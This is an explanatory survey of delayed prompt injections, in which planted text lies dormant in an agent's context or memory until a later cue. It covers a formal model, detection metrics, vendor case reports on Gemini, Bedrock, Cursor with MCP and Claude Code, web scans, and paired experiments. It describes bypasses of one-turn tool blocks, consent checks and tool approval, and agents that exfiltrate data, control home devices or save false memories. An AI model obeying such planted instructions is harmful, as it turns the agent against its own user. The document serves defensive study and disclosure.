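# Prompt injections that pass initial screening and act on a later cue

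## How an injection can wait, and where a system can check for it

A large language model is a program that continues text by predicting one fragment at a time from everything in its prompt. An AI agent runs such a model in a loop. The surrounding software prompts the model, checks the output for a request to use a tool (open a file, search the web, send an email), runs the tool and includes the result in the next prompt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes agents similarly and adds that some also have a memory.

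Indirect prompt injection exploits the step where tool results enter the prompt. An attacker with no access to the agent can hide instructions in content the agent will retrieve, such as an email or a web page, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems.

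A language model can obey instructions hidden in a web page because it has no built-in marker for which text in its prompt is an order and which is material to work on. David C illustrates this with a recruiter's screening tool in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The developer instructs the model to score each CV against the job requirements, and one applicant hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. Both texts reach the model in a single prompt. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in databases with queries that keep user input in a slot the database never executes, but a language model has no such slot. Developers can label retrieved text as data, and AI companies can train models to give it less authority, but these measures only lower the odds that the model obeys. David C thinks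 the problem may never be fixed as completely as it was in databases.

The standard benchmarks mostly test immediate injections, which are meant to take effect as soon as the agent reads them. A delayed injection leaves the agent's behaviour normal at first reading and takes effect only after a later cue, which may be a phrase from the user, a topic, a date or a tool call. These attacks have no settled name. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls them explosive prompts, and *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls them sleeper attacks. An older term, delayed tool invocation, comes from case reports on Google's Gemini. Most of these papers call the cue a trigger. In early work on prompt injection, Greshake and colleagues (2023) warned that an injection could copy itself into an agent's memory and so outlast the session.

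### Planting and activation

Li and colleagues give a formal account that fits most of the cases in the literature. Their unit is the interaction, meaning one user request and everything the agent does to answer it. Number the interactions t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each has a history h(t), which bundles the user's request, the state the agent started from, and the sequence of tool calls and results. The state s(t) is what the agent carries from one request to later ones: conversation history, long-term memory, and saved skills, which are stored procedures that the agent reuses on similar tasks. After each interaction the system updates that state:

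s(t+1) = f(s(t), h(t))

The function f stands for whatever the software does to carry information forward, such as appending the conversation to a log, saving a note or revising a skill. It is not malicious, and without it an agent would lose its user's instructions between messages.

Now let U(h(t)) equal 1 if the agent achieves the attacker's goal during interaction t, and 0 if it does not. An immediate injection aims for U(h(t)) = 1 in the same interaction that brings in the attacker's text. A delayed injection has two stages:

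- Planting: the attacker's text enters h(t), the update f carries it into s(t+1), and U(h(t)) = 0.
- Activation: k requests later the text, still present in the state, shapes what the agent does, and U(h(t+k)) = 1.

The user's request at t+k can be innocent, and the tools the agent calls in that interaction can return only clean data. The attacker's text arrives through s(t+k), which a check on incoming content does not cover.

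A user might ask an assistant that can read shared documents and send email to summarize a document in which an attacker has placed an instruction to email a private file to a stranger when the user makes a certain ordinary remark. At the first turn, the assistant opens the document, and its full text becomes part of the conversation. The assistant writes an accurate summary and makes no other tool call, because the user has not yet made the remark, so U = 0. At the second turn, the user makes the remark. The conversation now contains both the instruction and its cue, and the assistant calls the email tool to send the file, so U = 1, with k = 1. Someone who examined only the second turn would see a polite user and no retrieved content, and could not explain why the assistant sent the email.

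Szczepaniak and colleagues ran this two-turn episode in their experiments, and the conditional form of an attack succeeded more often than the plain command on every model they tested. They also point out that the attacker benefits because, between the first turn and the second, the planted sentence moves from freshly retrieved data, which some defences teach a model to distrust, to the conversation history, which the model treats as trusted.

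The two papers differ slightly on how normally the agent must behave when it first reads the injected text. Szczepaniak and colleagues require the agent to carry out the original request with the same tool calls it would have made on a clean document. Li and colleagues require only that the attacker's goal stays unmet, so the agent may save the attacker's text to memory or to a skill, which a defender can watch for. Their definition is also broader, covering planted false facts as well as instructions. In one of their simulated cases, a wrong product number entered the agent's stored context, and when the user later asked the agent to remove a discontinued product, it deleted the one the attacker had chosen.

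A delayed injection resembles a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model's weights so that a chosen input pattern triggers a chosen behaviour. But a delayed injection requires no access to training, and it is in text that the system stores, so a defender can in principle find and delete it without changing the model.

### Why a first-pass check can miss it

A first-pass check is any screening of content when it first enters the system, whether by a classifier, a second model or the agent's own refusal to obey. A delayed injection can get past this check for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

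One reason a delayed injection can pass screening is its grammar. Developers have trained most injection classifiers on commands, and a conditional sentence about a future event does not look much like a command. Szczepaniak and colleagues regard this as a gap in the training data and argue that a detector can learn to recognise conditionals from examples. That is plausible for the attacks they built, which all state a condition in words, but more examples of conditionals will not help a classifier catch a planted fact that contains neither a condition nor a command. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of memory poisoning (the planting of harmful content in an agent's long-term memory), argues that the subtler attacks have the same apparent meaning as legitimate content. It describes agents that store such text because it looks like a valid policy or past experience.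 David C also warns against lists of known bad phrases, since an attacker can always reword an attack.

Other checks watch what the agent does. A developer might let the agent read a document in a test environment and see whether it does anything odd, or might rely on the agent to refuse. Neither check catches the injection when it is planted, because it doesn't call for any harmful action until its cue arrives. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) claims more broadly that a poisoned memory is benign until it activates, so a defender has nothing to detect when the agent writes it or while it is stored. That is too strong as a general claim, because even while the agent's behaviour is benign, a detector that recognises conditionals can read the text and flag it. The claim is much better supported by the paper's example, in which an agent reads a web page during a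 research task and saves a note in its own words. Weeks later the user asks about backups, and the agent recalls the note and sends the data to the attacker. The note reads like the agent's own work, and may no longer contain the phrasing a detector could have caught on the page.

Content can change after a system has correctly checked it, so the system acts on an outdated result. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this flaw in language-model agents, using a benchmark of 66 user tasks. It adapted three countermeasures from systems security: rewriting the prompt, monitoring whether the checked item has changed, and combining the check and the use into one tool call. Together, these lowered the share of executed runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research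 for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes follow-up work that found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents, because a page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

An attacker can also add hostile text to a page after it has passed screening. This is not strictly a delayed injection, because the text did not exist when the page was first read, but the defender faces the same situation, in which an approved item later does harm. The remedy is different because even a better classifier would have found the page clean at screening, so the system has to check again when it uses the page.

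### Four places to check

A system can check for an injection when it first takes in content and at three later points. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of memory defences and their drawbacks, sorts those defences by whether they act when the agent writes a memory, when it reads one back, or just before a memory affects a decision. Each of the four points gives a defender different evidence.

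| Point | Evidence in hand | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | The original text and its source | The cue, the later request, any harmful act |
| Writing to memory | The proposed record, its source, the existing memory | The other records that will later appear beside it |
| Retrieval from memory | The record and the user's current request | The original wording, if the agent paraphrased it |
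| Action | The exact tool call and its arguments | The text that prompted the call, unless the system has kept track |

Researchers disagree about where to focus defences. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* argues for prioritising the write path over the input boundary, with narrow rules on what the agent may store, a record of each entry's source, and monitoring of entries after the write. *MemPoison* (2026) identifies a limit of that approach. A check at the time of writing must accept or reject each record without knowing how retrieval will later combine it with others, so two entries that look harmless separately can mislead the agent together. The study also includes a control that refuses every write, which prevents memory poisoning but makes the memory useless. A low attack rate is therefore weak evidence for a defence unless the defence's effect on ordinary work is also known.

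A system can check memories again when it retrieves them, with better evidence because it now knows the user's current request. Ordinary retrieval skips this check and ranks memories by similarity to the request, without considering trust. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a screen that uses a language model to judge each retrieved memory against the current request. The screen keeps a memory that contains a directive only if the source is trusted. The design also includes a policy on what the agent may save, so the screen can check entries that the policy failed to block.

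When an assistant is about to act, the system can apply rules that do not depend on a language model's judgment, and David C recommends putting more of the design effort at this stage. A rule that forbids the assistant from emailing strangers works whether or not anyone spotted the planted sentence. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that combines such rules with provenance by attaching signed records of origin to memories and checking those records before any sensitive action.

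The four points do not all apply to every attack. In the two-turn example, the planted sentence stayed in the conversation history and was never written to memory or retrieved by a memory search, so memory checks alone would have missed it. The system could have caught that attack only when it first read the sentence or when it acted on it.

### Recall, false alarms and attack success

Most detectors give each item a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags it. Suppose 1,010 documents arrive, of which 10 carry an injection. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 6 of the 10 and also flags 10 of the 1,000 harmless documents. Its recall, the share of malicious items it flags, is 60%, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags by mistake, is 1%. At a threshold of 0.2, it might flag 9 of the 10 along with 200 harmless documents. Recall rises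 to 90%, but the false-positive rate rises to 20%, and only 9 of the 209 flagged documents contain an injection. An agent that cannot read a fifth of its user's ordinary mail is not very useful, so researchers usually fix the false-positive rate at something like 1% or 5% and report the recall at that rate.

AUC, short for area under the curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two malicious items score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the malicious item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

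AUC measures only how well a detector ranks injections above harmless documents. If every injection scores 0.4 and every harmless document scores 0.1, the AUC is a perfect 1, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 catches none of the injections. Szczepaniak and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in released detectors, which ranked delayed injections fairly well but let most of them through at their default settings.

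Attack success rate measures the whole system. It is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, so it depends on which attempts are counted. If an attacker makes 100 attempts, the agent stores the planted text in 60 of them, and 30 of those later activate, the rate is 30% of all attempts but 50% of those that reached memory. Li and colleagues report figures of both kinds. Papers also define success differently. Li and colleagues use written rules for each case, and a program checks that the agent made the harmful tool calls in the right order and with the right details, such as the attacker's address.

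High recall does not guarantee a low attack success rate. If a detector flags six of ten injections but misses the only four that would work on the agent, its recall is 60%, yet as many attacks succeed as would without it.

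## Case reports from deployed assistants, and attacks seen in the wild

Most public evidence about delayed injections on real products comes from security researchers who attacked an assistant, told the vendor, and later published an account. They rarely say how many attempts they made, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate. The better accounts explain which safeguard the vendor had in place and how the delay bypassed it.

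### A block that lasted one turn

In November 2023, security researcher Johann Rehberger was testing Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini. The assistant could call tools called Extensions. Some looked up flights, hotels or YouTube videos, and the Workspace Extension could read the user's email and documents. In *Google Gemini*, published on his blog Embrace The Red in 2024, Rehberger reports that injected instructions could make the assistant call the harmless Extensions immediately, but never the Workspace Extension. He concluded that Google had foreseen the attack and stopped the assistant from calling sensitive tools in the same turn once untrusted data had entered the prompt.

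Google's block lasted only until the end of the turn in which untrusted data arrived. Rehberger sent an email that told the assistant to carry out a task at the user's next request. When asked to summarize the email, Gemini did not call the Workspace Extension. At the following request, it called the Extension, found a document in the user's drive and printed the contents into the chat. The block did not apply to this second turn because no new untrusted data had arrived, although the email's text was still in the conversation.

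The damage was small because the document appeared only on the user's own screen. Google had already fixed a flaw that let image links carry data out of the chat. Rehberger warned that the impact would be high if someone found another way to get data out, or if Google added tools that could write as well as read. He had reported the problem in November 2023, and Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue but did not say how it would respond.

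Google then added a tool that could write data, Gemini's long-term memory, which let paying subscribers store facts about themselves across sessions. The block on sensitive tools seemed to cover it while Gemini was reading an untrusted document. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (February 2025) describes how Rehberger got past the block with the same method. He uploaded a document and asked for a summary. Instructions in the document made Gemini include a conditional request in the summary and end with a question to the user. When he gave a short, ordinary answer, Gemini called the memory tool and saved several false details about him. Rehberger's explanation is that Gemini treated the answer as a direct instruction from the user.

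A careful reader could have noticed this attack, since the conditional request appeared in the summary and Gemini displays a notice with a link whenever it saves a memory. Google rated the likelihood and the impact as low, but said the product team might still fix the flaw. Rehberger agreed that the attack involved some trickery of the user, but argued that the harm to an individual could be significant because a false memory influences later sessions.

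He proposed requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive tool call once untrusted data has entered a conversation. The safeguard would then last as long as the danger. But users would have to confirm many calls, because most useful conversations with an assistant that reads mail will contain other people's text, and people stop reading a dialog they see all day.

Rehberger had also attacked ChatGPT's memory in 2024. Embrace The Red briefly mentions that an attacker in that case could do more than insert or alter stored facts.

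### Calendar invitations, a fix, and a way round the fix

*Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes delayed attacks against a much larger set of tools. It demonstrates 14 attack scenarios on Gemini's web and mobile apps and on Google Assistant. The attacker only has to send the victim an email, shared file or meeting invitation with instructions in its subject line or title. When the user asks about the week's events, Gemini reads the invitation's title with the rest of the calendar.

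Some of the scenarios changed Gemini's replies from then on, for instance by making it abusive. In most of those with physical effects, Gemini acted only after the user said something commonplace later in the conversation. It then opened the windows of the user's apartment, switched on the boiler, or launched Zoom and streamed video of the user.

Google's defences at the time stopped an injection read by one component, such as the calendar agent, from immediately activating an unrelated one, such as the agent that controls the home. The delay moved the second step into a later turn, as it had for Rehberger. Nassi and his co-authors rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risks, using a scheme they adapted from car security. The figure does not measure how often the attacks work.

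Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare fixes. It then required explicit confirmation for risky operations on Workspace data, across applications and on devices. It also improved its handling of suspicious links and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google says it reran the original prompts, with many variations, and confirmed that the defences held. It called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had carried out the attacks on the live product. With the fixes in place, the researchers lowered their risk ratings to between very low and medium.

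*Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes a later attempt to break these fixes. It was published on 3 June by SafeBreach, the security company that had taken part in the calendar research. The researcher attacked Gemini's voice assistant and delivered the text through phone notifications, which any messaging app can produce and which Gemini reads aloud on request. A voice assistant suits a delayed attack well because it opens the microphone when it asks a question, so the attacker can count on a reply.

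The known form of delayed tool invocation now failed in every attempt, although the post doesn't give the number of attempts. The researcher then noticed that Gemini would still open a window if it first asked the user for permission and the user said yes. The researcher inferred from this that Google's new check probably compared the user's last message with Gemini's last output to see whether a bare "yes" made sense as consent to the action.

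This check at the point of action is sensible, but it assumed that the user had taken in everything in the conversation record. The researcher found ways to make Gemini output a request for permission that the user would not hear or understand, next to a harmless question that the user would answer. The record then showed consent following the request, although the user had only been answering the harmless question.

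The researcher used this method to control home devices, start a Zoom stream, save a false memory and schedule a daily task. Earlier attempts to save memories had conflicting results. Rehberger had written to Gemini's memory with plain delayed invocation and reported it in December 2024. SafeBreach says the calendar team, which disclosed its work two months later, could not use the same technique to save memories or schedule recurring actions, and guesses that Google applied a stricter check to long-term features. Google may have changed something between the two attempts, or Rehberger may have found better wording.

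SafeBreach reported the new method on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated it. The post describes no retest of the improved classifier against reworded versions of the attack, so Google's statement is the only evidence given that the fix works. SafeBreach doubts that such fixes are enough while a single model handles both the system's instructions and the conversation, because an attacker then only has to look legitimate.

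### Memory that the user never sees written

In the Gemini cases, the user had to say something to trigger the attack. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that the next session can be enough to trigger one. Its researchers built a travel chatbot on Amazon's agent-building service, Bedrock Agents, with the memory feature on. At the end of each session, the service uses a language model to summarize the conversation, then adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

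In the test, a user gave the chatbot a link to a malicious page. The page's hidden instructions were aimed at the model that writes the session summary, so the chatbot's reply looked normal. At the end of the session, the summarizer copied the instructions into memory. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the chatbot completed the booking and sent the details to the attacker's server by requesting a web address that contained them.

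The delay here came from the way the service was built. The attacker didn't need to write a condition about a future event, because the text was addressed to a step that runs after the user has left. Summarizing also gave the attacker's words more authority, since they entered as web page content and came back as system instructions, which models tend to follow most closely.

Unit 42 ran the test with Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's protective filter, switched off, and describes the set-up as minimally protected. It also says the attack is not a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon replied that developers can easily mitigate the problem by enabling Guardrails with its policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 accepts that this filter and an optional pre-processing step would stop the specific attack, but it reports no run with either enabled. Unit 42 says the pre-processing step judges whether the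 user's input is safe, and in this attack that input was a link. The test is therefore weak evidence about a well-configured Bedrock agent, though it is still good evidence about how memory can carry an attack.

Cisco researchers found a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and named it MemoryTrap. In a 2026 Help Net Security interview, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler says the attacker's influence reached persistent memory and other places the agent trusts for instructions, so it could shape the agent's later behaviour. He says the flaw has been disclosed and fixed. The interview doesn't cover which safeguard the attack passed or what the fix changed, so the case documents another affected product but gives little detail about the mechanism.

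Habler warns more broadly that when one agent reads another's memory, it takes in whatever the other has stored, so a single poisoned entry can spread between sessions, users and the helper agents that a coding agent starts for background work. He recommends that companies record where each memory came from, give memories an expiry date, and scan them when they pass between agents. Claude Code edits files and runs commands, so a poisoned entry in its memory could do more damage than a false birthday in a chatbot's memory.

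### Tool descriptions that change after approval

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) demonstrated a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in how users approve an agent's tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a tool and supplies a description of it, which the agent's model reads to learn when and how to use the tool.

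The researchers connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to a trusted server for sending and reading WhatsApp messages and to a second server that they controlled. The second server at first offered a harmless trivia tool, which the user approved. At its second launch, it supplied a new description containing instructions for how the agent should use WhatsApp. The agent then sent the user's message history to a number the attacker had chosen. The description alone was enough to redirect the agent, so it never needed to call the trivia tool.

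Two safeguards failed. Some MCP clients show the user a tool's description at installation, but according to Invariant Labs they did not notify the user when the description later changed. Cursor also asked for confirmation before sending the WhatsApp message, but the dialog displayed an unfamiliar phone number and what seemed to be a short greeting. The stolen text was out of sight to the right, so the user could approve the message without seeing all of it.

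An attacker who controls the server can switch the description at any time, or only for certain users, which would make the attack hard to trace. The remedy is simpler than for the Gemini attacks because no classifier has to judge the text. A client can store the approved description, compare it with the current one at each launch, and ask the user again if they differ. The post does not report a response from Cursor's makers or any other vendor.

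Two days later the company added a version of the attack that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the victim a WhatsApp message containing instructions, which took effect when the agent listed the user's chats. The researchers found this immediate injection somewhat harder to make work. They suspect that models trust a tool's output less than its description. If so, a changed description is dangerous partly because it appears in a more trusted part of the model's context, as Unit 42's poisoned summary did.

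### What researchers have found in the wild

Researchers created all of the attacks described so far. Evidence about real attackers comes mostly from scans of public websites, and these scans have found many injections but almost none that wait for a later cue. There is no figure for how common delayed injections are.

The best count of prompt injections of all kinds is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026). The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive collected in October 2025 and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, 99% of which tried to replace the model's current task outright. Many came from site owners trying to keep AI systems from copying their content or to expose bots, and only 13 tried to steal data.

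The study sorts the injections into eight categories by technique, and none covers injections that act on a later cue. The category called "conditional targeting" covers text addressed specifically to AI systems, such as an instruction that applies only if the reader is an AI, which is already true when the model reads the page.

These results don't rule out delayed injections on the web, because Khodayari and colleagues found their candidates by searching for 3,963 phrases typical of known injections, many of them variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions. A planted sentence about some future request might contain none of these phrases, in which case the search would miss it. The 99% figure therefore partly reflects the search method. The researchers call their prevalence estimates lower bounds and note that they would miss obfuscated text, most text in other languages, and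 pages that show hostile content only to AI agents.

They also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, which they asked to summarize the affected pages in four formats. Small models reading plain text followed the injections most often, in 8% of runs. A test with a single request cannot measure a delayed injection, because such an injection is meant to leave the summary normal, and the researchers would have scored a normal summary as a failed attack.

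Google scanned several monthly versions of the same archive in 2026. It also searched for known phrases first, then used Gemini to classify the matches and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a small number of attempts at theft or destruction, mostly crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the post gives no count, so the category could have been very small to begin with. Google saw no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025, and inferred that attackers had not yet adopted that research at scale. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more cases on live sites, also found by searching for stock phrases.

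The closest example of a delayed injection on a malicious website comes from a March 2026 report by Unit 42, which presents 12 cases from its own monitoring and lists 22 techniques. One page advertised a scam product and contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Some of its code waited before decoding the hidden text, so that a scanner inspecting the page as it loaded would find nothing. The code delays when the text appears, but the injection needs no later cue once an agent can read it, so this is another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad checker.

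In public reports, businesses have come closer to a true delayed attack than criminals have. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant lasting recommendations in an assistant's memory. The links were behind buttons that offered to summarize a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The prompt was meant to influence the assistant later, when the user asked for advice on the company's subject. Free software for making such buttons was marketed as a way to get cited by AI systems.

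These prompts had the two stages of a delayed injection, planting and activation, but they entered as the user's own message, so a defence that distrusts retrieved content would not have applied to them. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It does not say how many memories the assistants saved or whether any recommendation changed. The report is evidence that real organisations will try to plant text for later use when the tools are cheap and they stand to gain commercially.

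There is less evidence about criminal tools. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. That suggests growing interest in injection, but it is not evidence that anyone is selling a delayed version.

The places researchers have searched are also poor places to find delayed injections. Rehberger, Nassi and SafeBreach delivered their attacks by email, calendar, uploaded document and phone notification, and a web archive contains none of these. The companies that run mail services and assistants could search these channels, as Microsoft did with links. To count delayed injections, they would have to connect a planted sentence with a tool call made turns or weeks later, which requires tracking where the text in an agent's context came from.

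### What a case report can establish

A demonstration on a live product proves that the attack was possible on that product, in that configuration, on that date. That may be all a vendor needs to know when deciding whether to fix something. For example, Rehberger needed only one success to show that Google's block ended too early.

Case reports are weak evidence of how often an attack would work. Researchers adjust their wording until an attack succeeds, then publish it, usually without the failed attempts. Most also played both attacker and victim, so they knew what the user would say next. A real attacker needs the victim to open the right document, continue the conversation and overlook any odd text in the reply. Google's low rating of the memory attack may have been reasonable for these reasons, but neither Google nor Rehberger published data that would settle the question.

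Readers also can't learn from a case report whether a flaw still exists. Between 2023 and 2025, Gemini had a block that expired too soon, then fixes that stopped the known technique, then a bypass of those fixes, and then an improved classifier that no outsider has publicly tested. An account of any one stage would mislead a reader who took it to describe Gemini today. Estimating how often attacks succeed requires repeated attempts under fixed conditions, which a 2026 trial on nine products and the laboratory studies of memory attacks were meant to provide.

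## Controlled experiments within one conversation

The case reports can't show whether delay itself helps an attacker, because the researchers seldom ran the same attack without a delay. Szczepaniak and colleagues made that comparison in August 2026 by running an immediate and a delayed version of each attack on the same agents under the same conditions.

### The paired test

The experiment uses 896 pairs of prompt injections in AgentDojo, a public test environment in which an agent works with a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel service and office suite. Both versions in a pair have the same attacker's goal, the same document carrying the instruction and the same agent tools, but one tells the agent to act immediately and the other tells it to act when the user makes a certain later remark. The goals fall into nine families, including financial fraud, credential theft and mass phishing,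 with roughly 100 pairs in each.

Every episode has two turns: a harmless request that leads the agent to the document, then the remark that serves as the cue. Agents facing the immediate version get the same second message, so both versions have two chances to work. The researchers count an attack as successful if, at either turn, the agent calls a tool they had matched to the goal in advance (such as the payment tool for financial fraud) and the call runs in the simulated environment.

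This rule checks which tool the agent called and whether the call had a valid format. Unlike the rules of Li and colleagues, it apparently doesn't check whether the money or email went to the attacker. An innocent email could therefore count as a success. That can't have happened often, because four of the seven models had no successes on the immediate version, over both turns and with the same tools available.

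The table gives the share of the 896 pairs in which each version succeeded. The last two columns can add up to more than the delayed total because some agents acted at both turns.

| Model | Immediate | Delayed | Delayed: acted at first turn | Delayed: acted at the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 0.3% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 17.1% |
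| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

On average, the delayed version succeeded in 16.5% of pairs and the immediate version in 2.4%. The difference is statistically significant on every model by McNemar's test, which takes only the pairs where the two versions had different outcomes and measures how far they depart from an even split. On Grok-4.20, about 306 pairs worked only in the delayed form and none worked only in the immediate form. On each Qwen model, the counts were about 19 and zero. If the two versions were equally effective, the chance of all 19 pairs favoring the same version would be 2 × (1/2)^19, or about four in a million. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the test treats pairs as independent, while the researchers' generator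 reuses sentences across them.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence, because Grok-4.20 and Llama-3.1-70B together account for about 60% of the average gap. A different choice of models would have produced a quite different average.

### What the second turn contributes

Having a second opportunity to obey does not by itself explain why delayed injections do better than immediate ones. The researchers recorded the turn at which each agent acted. The immediate version never succeeded at the second turn on any model, although the agent had received the same user message and the instruction was still in the conversation. The delayed version succeeded mostly at the second turn. On Grok-4.20, in 99% of its successes, the agent did nothing harmful when it first read the injection and acted only after the cue.

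Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. This small model obeyed 13.4% of the immediate injections, and in 10.3% of pairs it acted on the delayed version before the cue arrived. It did nothing harmful at the first turn and then acted at the second in only 8.4% of pairs, fewer than half of its successes. Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that the model follows injected instructions largely indiscriminately. A defender who let this agent read the document in a test environment would catch many of the attacks, because the agent often acts without waiting for the cue.

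As the researchers describe the design, the user's second message contained the cue in every episode, and there was no control with an unrelated second message. The results establish that the agents waited for the second turn, but they don't fully establish that the agents waited for the cue, because an agent that acted on any second message would have produced the same figures.

Success rates differed widely among the three kinds of cue the researchers used, which is indirect evidence that the agents were responding to the cue. On Grok-4.20, attacks using the most effective kind succeeded in 59.6% of attempts, compared with 2.3% for the least effective. The three kinds ranked in the same order on all the models that were appreciably vulnerable. The overall success rates therefore depend on the mix of cues in the test set as well as on the models.

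Szczepaniak and colleagues argue that delay helps attackers most against capable, well-aligned models, because those models refuse immediate injections. Grok-4.20 and Llama-3.1-70B fit that account, but Qwen2.5-72B does not. It is about the same size as Llama-3.1-70B and refused immediate injections just as reliably, yet it also resisted nearly all of the delayed ones. The Qwen models often described the planted text as a phishing attempt, and most of their few failures involved a single goal, getting an outsider into a Slack workspace. Resistance to immediate injections doesn't reliably predict resistance to delayed ones, but seven models are too few to show that better alignment makes the problem worse.

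### A model trained to resist injection

Developers can also train a model to disregard instructions in retrieved text, as researchers did with Llama-3.3-70B to produce Meta-SecAlign-70B. They gave the model pairs of responses to prompts containing injections and trained it to prefer the response that kept to the user's task over the one that obeyed the injection. The prompt format has a separate slot for untrusted text, and the model learns to treat whatever is in that slot as data to process.

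Szczepaniak and colleagues compared Meta-SecAlign-70B with ordinary Llama-3.3-70B on 2,002 pairs in AgentDojo. Meta-SecAlign's training eliminated immediate attacks, which had succeeded 18.7% of the time, and cases in which the agent acted on a delayed injection at first reading, which had occurred 12.0% of the time. But delayed injections still succeeded at the cue 11.8% of the time, down from 17.1%. The true figure is probably two or three points higher, because the researchers couldn't exclude episodes in which the conversation exceeded the model's length limit and the model returned nothing.

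Their explanation is that by the time the cue arrives, the planted instruction has moved from the slot for untrusted data, where the training applies, into the trusted conversation history. SecAlign's training examples have a single turn, so they don't cover this situation.

The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. By the second turn, the immediate instructions were also part of the conversation history, and no model obeyed them there, so being in the history is not enough to make a model follow an instruction. The models may have already dealt with the immediate instruction at the first turn, while the conditional one was still open. In that case, the open condition accounts for at least part of the result.

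There are other possible explanations. The model may treat the user's remark as the approval that the planted sentence requires. A conditional sentence may differ too much from the plain commands in SecAlign's training data for the training to carry over. The user may also ask for so little at the second turn that no real task competes with the planted one. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by moving the retrieved text back into the untrusted slot before the second turn, or by planting a condition that is already true when the model first reads it. Szczepaniak and colleagues report neither test.

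Work on other attacks suggests that position matters. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) summarises a study in which forged markers of a more trusted role, placed inside a tool's output, raised attack success from about 5% to 32%. It also cites a survey of 17 chatbot plugins for websites, eight of which let outsiders tamper with the conversation history, making injections three to eight times as successful. These attackers falsified the role label on their text, which a delayed injection does not do. Ordinary agent software usually keeps the label on a tool result when it sends the conversation to the model again.

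SecAlign also behaves over several turns in a way that the explanation doesn't predict. In an example from *Heads of Security* (2026), a user asked a SecAlign model to write a title for a video, then asked about programming languages and later about becoming an accountant. The model treated the new questions as material for more video titles, giving too little authority to later messages from a trusted user. This is only one conversation, but it raises the possibility that single-turn training makes a model unreliable at later turns in general, and that its trust in the conversation history is only part of the problem.

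### Trials on nine products

In August 2026 Szczepaniak and colleagues also tried 30 delayed and 30 immediate attacks on each of nine commercial products: Google Assistant and eight coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Amazon's Kiro and Qwen Code). The researchers put each instruction in a file in a code repository they controlled, told the agent to download and read the repository, and then sent a short follow-up message containing the cue. They counted an attack as successful if sensitive data they had planted reached their server.

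Success rates for the delayed attacks ranged from 43% on Codex to 83% on Gemini CLI. The immediate attacks failed in all 30 attempts on each of eight products and succeeded once (3%) on Gemini CLI.

The rates are very uncertain because there were so few attempts. The 95% interval is 27% to 61% for a rate of 43%, and 0% to 11% for a rate of 0%. Codex and Claude Code, at 43% and 50%, may be equally vulnerable, so the figures can't be used to rank most of the products. But the gap between the two versions is much too wide to be chance, since the bottom of the Codex interval is well above 11%, the top of the interval for a rate of 0%.

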